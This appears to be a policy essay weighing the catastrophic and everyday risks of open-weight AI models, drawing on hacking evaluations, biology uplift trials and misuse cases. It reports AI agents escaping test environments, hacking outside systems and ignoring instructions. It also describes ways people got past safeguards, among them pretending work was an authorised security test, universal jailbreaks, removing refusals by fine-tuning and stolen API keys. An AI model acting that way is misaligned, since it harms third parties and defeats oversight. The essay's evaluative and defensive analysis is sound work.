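Computing costs limit who can build and use models. Even at 4 bits each, the 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1,400 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 chips like the one in Magdeburg, and processing text takes more memory. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 will therefore rent it from a host of their choice, on a machine they do not control. Almost no one can train a rival to it. Free weights also do little for people who lack computers, internet access or training. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that fewer than 10% of people used AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, although open models had been free to download for years.

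Use is concentrated as well, as the download counts from Hugging Face show. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight and came from five Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Five competing companies have less power over customers than one, but a single government regulates all five and could tell them to stop publishing weights, much as Washington told Anthropic to stop selling. Users would keep the weights they had already downloaded but wouldn't get the next generation.

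Publishing a model can strengthen its original developer. Seger and colleagues note that a company can add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire from a community that already knows its tools. They suggest more direct ways to share power than publishing, such as citizens' assemblies on major decisions and taxes on exceptional profits. They also describe how to share the benefits of a model that designs drugs but could also design poisons. A supervised laboratory could run it and make the medicines available to anyone who needs them, without giving anyone else the model.

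The French Council suspects that talk of catastrophic risk is a strategy by large technology companies, which can use it to justify keeping the best models and the revenue to themselves. Companies do have that incentive, but the June order is a poor example of it, because the government imposed the restriction on Anthropic against the company's will and at its expense. Outsiders can also test whether a model is dangerous, whatever the company's motives.

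SEA-LION's history supports a more modest version of the claim about power. AI Singapore built the third version on Google's Gemma 2. In 2025 it adopted a base model from China, according to DigiconAsia's *Sea-lion AI multilingual large language model hits new performance/accessibility milestone* (2025). It still depended on a large foreign developer, but it could switch developers without the old one's permission and keep the models it had already made. It can keep switching only while several developers publish good models. If they all stopped, AI Singapore could continue improving the last model it downloaded, but it would fall further behind every year.

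## What the catastrophic-risk argument rests on

Nobody has yet traced a catastrophe to an open-weight model, so the case for restricting the strongest ones depends on a forecast. Critics of open release expect that a published model will one day help someone kill a great many people or cripple systems that a whole country needs. Several things would have to go wrong together for that to happen:

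1. The model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through the production of a virus.
2. Its safeguards do not stop the attacker.
3. Someone with enough skill wants to do serious harm with it.
4. That person obtains whatever else the attack needs, such as laboratory equipment, money or a way into a network.
5. The victims' defences fail, and badly enough for the harm to become catastrophic.

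The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeed. Suppose 100 people want to carry out a certain attack and all of them have a capable model without safeguards. Each has a 1 in 10 chance of mastering the technique, 1 in 10 of getting the materials and 1 in 10 of beating the defences. Each person therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. If a new model doubles each person's chance of mastering the technique, the chance of at least one success rises to 18.1%, so releasing the model adds 8.6 percentage points.

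Now suppose the materials are so hard to get that only 1 person in 10,000 manages it. The same doubling raises the total from 0.01% to 0.02%. These invented numbers illustrate why evidence about a model's ability cannot settle the argument alone, since ability matters a great deal when the other steps are easy and very little when one of them is hard.

Most of the evidence concerns hacking, which researchers can test safely on a computer and which requires few materials.

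### AISI's hacking tests of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* contains the most detailed public measurements of dangerous ability in open models. AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro and looked for earlier closed models that had performed equally well.

The first test has 70 short tasks in skills such as finding vulnerabilities, taking programs apart and breaking codes. AISI rates 18 as suitable for a technical person who knows little about security, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten years and 8 for someone with more. Each model had five attempts at each task, using up to 2.5 million tokens each time. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was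 five months older.

The second test, called "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not among the best models at hacking even then.

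AISI combined the two results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025.

The open models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so an attacker's actual costs could differ.

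AISI notes that its simulated network has no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI has fewer networks than short tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. It could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because the next step was too hard or because the model could not sustain a long plan. AISI did not tune its setup to the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

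GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February 2026 and earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The July results did not show whether or when open models would make similar jumps.

### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code (CAISI, 2026). The model receives a flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the flaws, while the leading closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

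On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all the steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten can understate the risk, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had a 10% chance, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts would give 90%. But ten runs are too few to pin the rate down (it could be below 1% or above 40%), and in a real network the failed attempts might alert the victim. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. Such an attack would be very bad for a small company but not a catastrophe. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*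 similarly reports that the model could sustain long attacks much better than GLM-5.2 but produced no verified solution on the security firm's hardest set.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why such a strong model was so much weaker at hacking. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's models, as the US government alleged, it would have learned little about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block those requests. If that is right, safeguards on a closed model also slow down the open models that copy it. This explanation is still a guess, and open models in general did not stay weak at hacking for long.

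GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in the company's own tests. That was more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%, though Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.0% and 76.5%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had not intended the model's skill at exploiting flaws to grow so much. The company achieved the whole improvement by training GLM-5.2 further, and that model's weights were already public. A safety test of a published model therefore cannot show how capable a well-equipped group could later make it.

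Outside testers confirmed the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

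Anthropic went further in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), writing that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete working attacks without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. But CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier, and the Japanese result points the same way.

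In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone could download the model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with better security than the old ones. Neither completed AISI's hardest network. Mythos 5 is one of the two models that Anthropic had to withdraw in June, about five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release.

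### How long the lag is

The lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. If a bank has access to the best closed model in April, it has until open models catch up to find and repair the flaws that such a model can expose.

Several groups have used different methods to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* measures the lag in general ability with an index that combines many tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index for hacking. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long a human would need for the hacking tasks they can complete. Mozilla also used task length, but not only for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions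 private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |
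| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

The estimated lags for hacking are mostly longer than those for general ability, which fits the Kimi K3 result. Public and private benchmarks may give different lags because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides an example. Z.ai had placed the model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a well-known public programming test, against 87% for Opus 4.8. On a private test written by CAISI, the scores were 42%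 and 61%. Lags estimated from public benchmarks are therefore probably somewhat too short.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that later date.

All these figures measure time from the public release of a closed model. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Defenders given early access to a laboratory's models can therefore have more time than the table shows, but no one else does.

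The risk from open models can grow even if they stay the same distance behind the frontier. AISI judged in December that the gap had broadly held since July, while the hacking ability of openly available models had increased. An open model five months behind the frontier is harmless if frontier models were harmless five months ago, but not if they could already disable hospitals.

### How well safeguards hold

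*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards with enough effort. Developers can therefore at most make this harder.

Tests of an unmodified open model therefore show only the minimum an attacker could get from it. For GLM-5.2, even that minimum was considerable. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but none of its 10 exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The two findings are compatible if SaferAI's tasks also lacked an obvious criminal purpose. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused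 so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test.

When CAISI and AISI compared Kimi K3 with closed models, they switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure the most those models could do. The closed models' average of 20 successes in 41 therefore reflects what they can do without those safeguards, and an ordinary customer would get much less. A criminal may find a weaker model that always helps more useful than a stronger one that usually refuses. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI also argues that the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest.

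Closed models' safeguards fail too. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Anthropic's protected models. That comparison is useful, but it favors Anthropic's models because Anthropic chose the techniques. Amazon's researchers had also found a way around Fable 5's safeguards only three months before. A fairer comparison would use the least protected closed model of similar ability, because an attacker would choose that one.

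The developer of a closed model can fix its mistakes after release. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025 and then rolled back after outsiders reported that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

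Removing dangerous material from the training data might protect a model even after its weights are published, because the model never learns the material and so doesn't rely on refusals that users could remove. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which this filtering substantially reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. In one experiment, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's attempt to filter data for gpt-oss did not work. Filtering appears to work best when it removes a whole scientific field. It is much less promising for hacking, because a programmer who learns how to fix a security flaw also learns a good deal about how to exploit it.

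### Attackers, money and defences

The July tests also suggest that attackers may need less skill. In AISI's simulated network, the models planned and carried out the steps without human guidance, so someone who lacks the skill to carry out an attack alone might be able to start one and wait. They would still have to get into a network first, and to recognise when the model had gone wrong.

Hardware is a modest obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up 753 gigabytes at 8 bits each and would fill the memory of about ten chips like the one in the Magdeburg hospital. Few criminals own a machine that large. Most would rent one, which leaves a payment record and gives the hosting company a chance to notice the misuse, but a gang or a government could buy its own.

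The last link, the failure of defences, depends partly on how fast people install fixes. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code some time before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to work out the flaws from these fixes. The model produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords.

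This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the target was a real product with about 200 million users. Mozilla could defend against such attacks by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. The researchers attacked their own copies of the browser, and a criminal would still have to lure people to the page and turn stolen passwords into money or damage.

For hacking, the evidence is good on ability and safeguards, fair on defences and poor on whether the result would be catastrophic. None of these tests involved a power grid, water system or hospital network that people were defending. According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, although its weights had been public for more than a month.

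### Biology

Making a virus requires materials and practical skill that a hacker can largely do without, and lacking them may stop an attacker. A successful biological attack could also kill far more people than most computer attacks. AISI warns against inferring other dangerous abilities from its hacking results, so biology needs its own evidence, and there is much less of it than there is for hacking.

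CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. SaferAI found that the model refused no biology task. Both results are evidence of weak safeguards, but neither shows that the model's answers would be useful in a laboratory.

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training a copy of the model to be as capable as they could make it at tasks related to biological threats, and letting it search the web. This version still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of biological risk, at which it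 requires stronger safeguards. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

The method is better than testing the model as published, but OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, and it measured performance on tests, not in a laboratory. The result is also dated, since o3 came out in April 2025 and CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December with the extra biological safeguards it uses at the "High" level. General ability doesn't reliably predict a particular danger, as Kimi K3's hacking results showed, but the reassurance about gpt-oss can't simply be extended to the open models of 2026. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

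Controlled trials measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The most informative trial took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. The tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic code. Only 5.2% of the group with models (about four people) completed the core of the process, compared with 6.6% of the group without (about five people).

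The novices with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

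*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found a much larger effect on biological problems that could be solved at a computer, without lab work. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The most natural explanation for the larger effect is that models in 2025 were very good at supplying knowledge but much less good at teaching hands-on lab skills.

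These trials are decent evidence that a novice with a mid-2025 model would probably have failed, but they are weak evidence about the present. The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025, and by June 2026 an attacker could download a model that was generally more capable than any the volunteers had used. The trial was also too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, which added 8.6 percentage points in the example of the 100 attackers. It did not include trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from help with planning, although probably few of them want to start an epidemic.

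Open weights do not change the supply of materials. Many companies that make DNA to order check the customer and the sequence, and a better model does not make them less careful, though it might help someone look for a supplier that does not check. The biological argument depends as much on how well suppliers check orders as on what a model can do, and tests of models do not measure this.

The argument from biology thus concerns the worst possible outcome but has the weakest evidence. The trials do not rule out a small chance of an engineered epidemic, which some readers will consider enough to justify caution. They also do not provide the proof of danger that others would want before giving up useful models.

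### Loss of control

Some researchers fear that an AI system could cause a catastrophe without any malicious user, if it pursued something its operators did not want and they could not stop it. Small versions of this happened in 2026, though none came close to a catastrophe. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers of AI agents that escaped test environments and hacked into outside systems, among them the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne.

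A serious loss of control may well happen first in an unreleased closed model. Developers have their most capable models before anyone else does, run them for long periods on their own computers, and sometimes switch off safeguards to measure what the models can do. Open models are months behind these. A ban on publishing weights would do nothing about this danger at its source, and it would take away one of the tools that outside researchers use to study it.

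Open weights would make the problem worse once an open model reaches the same level, because thousands of people may then be running copies without any monitoring, and nobody can switch them all off. If a closed laboratory reports an incident, governments have some months to act before open models catch up.

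## Misuse seen so far and what it says about catastrophe

The best-documented harm from open-weight models is AI-generated sexual imagery of women and children. Reports of AI-assisted computer attacks are newer, and investigators often cannot tell which model the attackers used. Both sides cite this record as evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Opponents of restrictions point out that no catastrophe has happened yet, while supporters point to the many smaller harms that have already occurred.

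### Sexual images of real people

For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt searched Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, for derivative models that imitate a particular person. Between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024, users uploaded 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", and other users downloaded them 14.9 million times. The researchers then labelled a smaller set from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. Of the 2,083 models in it that imitated real people, 96% depicted women. Not all the targets on Civitai were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

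It is unclear how many of these downloads led to sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but Civitai forbids sexual images of real people, which gave them a reason to hide a model's purpose. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and nobody can count what people make on their own computers, where one download may produce no images or thousands.

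Open release mattered because it let users retrain the models and run them without filters. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, and Black Forest Labs published those of Flux. Most uploaders fine-tuned such models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small file of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged. This can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

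Uploads of models that imitate celebrities jumped in August 2024, the month the open-weight image model Flux came out. By December, 44% of new Flux LoRAs (small add-ons that customize the model) on Civitai imitated a real person. The timing is decent evidence that Flux's release increased this kind of misuse.

The gravest form of misuse is AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse (*Harm without limits*, 2026). They identified 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, compared with 13 in 2024. In the first half of 2026 they found 6,310 images, 40% more than in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

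These figures count what analysts found, so they are not a reliable measure of how much exists. The 2025 total was only 14% higher than the 2024 total, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the charity counted the same way in both years, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third in 2025 before it surged in 2026. Offenders probably did not reduce their output that much and then increase it again. The numbers could also have changed this way because analysts looked in different places or offenders left different material in view.

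The charity's analysts call open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders, because they run offline and nobody moderates them. In December 2025 they found 202 models on one hidden forum, including some that offenders had trained to reproduce the likeness of known victims. Some forums ban members who try to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because they fear the provider could trace them. This is unusually direct evidence that offenders choose open models to avoid monitoring, though the charity doesn't say what share of the images came from open models.

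Hosting sites can reduce casual access. In the hand-labelled set, 18% of the models on Civitai imitated real people, compared with 4% on Hugging Face, which forbids publishing such content without the person's consent. Civitai bans photorealistic models of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found none there. But a determined offender can still share the files elsewhere, as the hidden forum shows.

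Restricting frontier models would do almost nothing to stop this misuse, because the image generators involved run on home computers and people already have copies. At the time of the study, users were still downloading one early version of Stable Diffusion more than 3 million times a month. The harm most clearly due to open release therefore supports rules for small image models.

### Attacks with open-source agents

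In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream described an attack by AI agents on an Asian government, soon identified as Taiwan's. Between 1 and 4 July the attackers compromised 85 sets of login details and copied more than 2,564 personnel records, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* (2026). The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT (2026) reports that Dream counted 17 sub-agents working in 12 waves, with up to eight running at a time. One checked another's findings, and a third looked for new techniques when the first approach failed.

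The attackers then scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, which mentions no break-in there. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack from overseas that "combined conventional operations with AI agents such as OpenClaw", according to KEYT, an American news station. Dream also stressed that such a system needs careful human adjustment, so the attack was less automatic than some headlines implied.

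CyberScoop attributes the attack to open-source AI models, but the two tools it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks, software that breaks a job into steps and sends each step to an open or closed model. The AI Incident Database lists both frameworks but no particular model. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as an authorised security test. They would not have needed that story if they had already removed the model's refusals, so a privately modified model is less likely, though they could still have used an unmodified open one. The case is good evidence that agents can carry out much of a real intrusion, but it is weak evidence about open weights.

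Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the model in a second case. A Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai connected Hermes to a DeepSeek model and directed it by text message. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent looked up 84 installations of a program with a known flaw, found one running a vulnerable version and failed to break in. It then chose a more widely used program, sampled about 100 of its 25,209 installations in China and found three vulnerable versions. That attack also failed, because the forms it needed required a login. Working by hand, the same hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

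DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the hacker used the company's API, so DeepSeek could have logged the requests and closed the account, as the provider of a closed model could. The hacker also tried Western tools through a proxy, and OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests and disabled an account it linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks the hacker settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive model available, which would mean that lax safeguards mattered more than downloadable weights.

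### Misuse of closed models

Attackers have used closed models at least as ambitiously as open ones. In late 2025, suspected Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into several, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and Anthropic considers its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. In another operation, a suspected affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters took login tokens from more than 40 companies' accounts in about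 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A third group, based in the Chinese city of Changsha and including two undergraduates, had agents search network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

Closed access did not prevent these crimes. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with authorities and other companies, but often only after the attackers had taken the data. It found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which it attributes to their additional safeguards. Another reason may be that few people had access to Mythos and Fable 5 reached the public only in June.

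Closed access did provide a detailed record. Anthropic could describe the groups' targets, tools and working methods, and even report that one of the Changsha operators was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company.

### What investigators can and cannot see

A closed provider can search its own logs, but investigators usually need luck to learn which model an attacker ran in private. Anthropic's long list of cases therefore doesn't by itself show that criminals prefer closed models.

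Most of the other known cases came to light partly through luck. Dream discovered the Taiwan operation through an online archive of nearly 1,400 files. Unit 42 saw the Zhuhai hacker's files because the agent, in response to a message, opened the hacker's entire home directory to the internet. Trend Micro, another security company, used leaked conversations to describe how a group with an AI agent broke into six Mexican government bodies around the new year. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which the attacker mentioned, during the ransom negotiations, having used frontier models. A more careful attacker would have stolen the database without leaving any sign of which model had helped.

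Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with private copies of open ones. If closed providers detect and publish 20 of the closed-model attacks, and investigators trace only one of the others to an open model, the public record will show 20 times as many attacks with closed models as with open ones. Nobody can correct the record for this difference in detection because the real detection rates are unknown.

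Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and it describes them as the most notable rather than typical. It sells monitored access, so it benefits commercially when readers conclude that monitoring works. In image abuse, the bias partly runs the other way, because researchers can count derivative models on a public site but cannot see how many abusive requests a closed service received. Comparing totals for open and closed models is therefore almost useless in either field. Individual cases are more useful because they show what attackers managed to do and what stopped them.

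### Whether monitoring deterred attackers

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks the risk of exposure kept many attackers away from capable AI until June 2026. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he writes that closed models had been able to carry out long hacking tasks since November 2025, but anyone who used them left logs with the provider. Even attackers who created fake accounts and tricked the model into helping risked having their methods, goals and targets exposed later. Saxe argues that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 removed that risk because an attacker can fine-tune it to accept any request and run it on eight chips "in a warehouse somewhere". He expected this to lead to a black market in private access to such models.

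Saxe offers no data for the deterrent effect, and Anthropic's cases are evidence against a strong one. State spies, extortionists and an activist all used Claude while the company was logging their requests. Some also made the logs misleading by stealing API keys, the codes that charge a program's use of a model to a customer's account. Their requests then appeared to come from the Anthropic customers who owned the keys. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, and the activist, who targeted European political parties, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

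The Zhuhai hacker did not avoid logs altogether either, sending attack requests straight to DeepSeek's servers but using a proxy for the American tools. This was perhaps because a Chinese company seemed less likely to give its records to foreign investigators. If so, whether logs deter misuse depends partly on who keeps them.

The cases do not rule out a weaker claim, that logs deter some attackers. Anthropic can report only on attackers who used its models despite the logs, not on those who stayed away because of them. The forums that ban cloud services show that some offenders do choose their tools for fear of being traced, though people who share images of child abuse may be more cautious than a government's spies, who run little risk of arrest at home. Anthropic also hindered the attackers it caught by closing their accounts and passing their methods to defenders.

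A clear rise in AI-assisted attacks after June 2026 would support Saxe, but closed models and agent frameworks were improving at the same time, so the rise would be hard to interpret. The black market Saxe predicted would be better evidence. Anthropic describes a busy trade in stolen access to closed models, which suggests that in mid-2026 many criminals still preferred a better model that logged their use to a slightly weaker one that didn't. That may change as open models improve. The safest conclusion is that monitoring deters some attackers and interrupts others, and that private copies remove both effects.

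### What quiet years can show

Some defenders of open release argue that the risk of catastrophe is low because none is known to have followed in the nearly four years since Meta's first LLaMA weights leaked. A catastrophe would be hard to miss, so detection bias matters less here than it does for thefts, although investigators might fail to identify the model involved. The main weakness of this argument is that four years is a very short record for judging the risk of a rare event.

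If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of four years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)⁴. Statisticians commonly reject a value of *p* when it would give the observed result less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)⁴ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. By this standard, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above about 53%.

Stronger models have an even shorter record. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic compared with its own Mythos Preview on the ability to build working attacks, had been public for about three months by early December 2026.

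| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of four quiet years | Chance of three quiet months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 66% | 97% |
| 50% | 6% | 84% |

Suppose someone initially thinks that a 1% and a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe are equally likely. Four years without a catastrophe should raise their probability for the lower figure from 50% to 59%, because the chance of such a period is about 96% if the yearly risk is 1% and 66% if it is 10%. Starting again from 50% for a stronger model, three months without a catastrophe should raise it only to 50.6%. Three months would usually pass without a catastrophe even if the yearly risk were 50%.

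The four years of experience with earlier models do not make up for the missing evidence, because most of those models lacked the abilities that worry critics. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant from the day of release, but attackers need time to learn a new model and plan an operation, so the risk should be lower in the first months than later.

None of this shows that the risk is high. The 53% figure is the highest risk consistent with the record, not an estimate. A yearly risk of one in a million is also consistent with every number in the table. The years without a catastrophe do count against people who predicted disaster from particular weaker models. For example, anyone who was confident that Llama 2 would lead to mass death was wrong, so their later forecasts deserve less trust.

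### Whether small harms foretell large ones

Critics sometimes infer the opposite, that thousands of smaller abuses are early signs of a catastrophe. This reasoning works for earthquakes because small and large ones come from the same process, and they become roughly ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Seismologists can therefore use counts of small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones occur.

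Ten times as many fake sexual pictures would be a terrible harm in itself, but it would not make an engineered epidemic noticeably more likely. Making such a picture takes photographs, a computer and the wish to do it, and the harm is complete when the picture exists or spreads. A biological attack takes laboratory skill, materials and a wish to kill at random. The image cases do support one step of the argument about catastrophe, because they show that once weights are public, thousands of people will adapt a model for purposes its developer forbids and share the results.

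Hacking is closer to the earthquake case, since a thief and a saboteur start with much the same steps. But a forecast needs both the number of break-ins and the fraction that turn into catastrophes, and more reports of theft would improve only the estimate of the first. Suppose AI helps criminals break into 10,000 organisations a year. The yearly risk of catastrophe is about 1% if one break-in in a million turns into one, but 0.001% if the figure is one in a billion.

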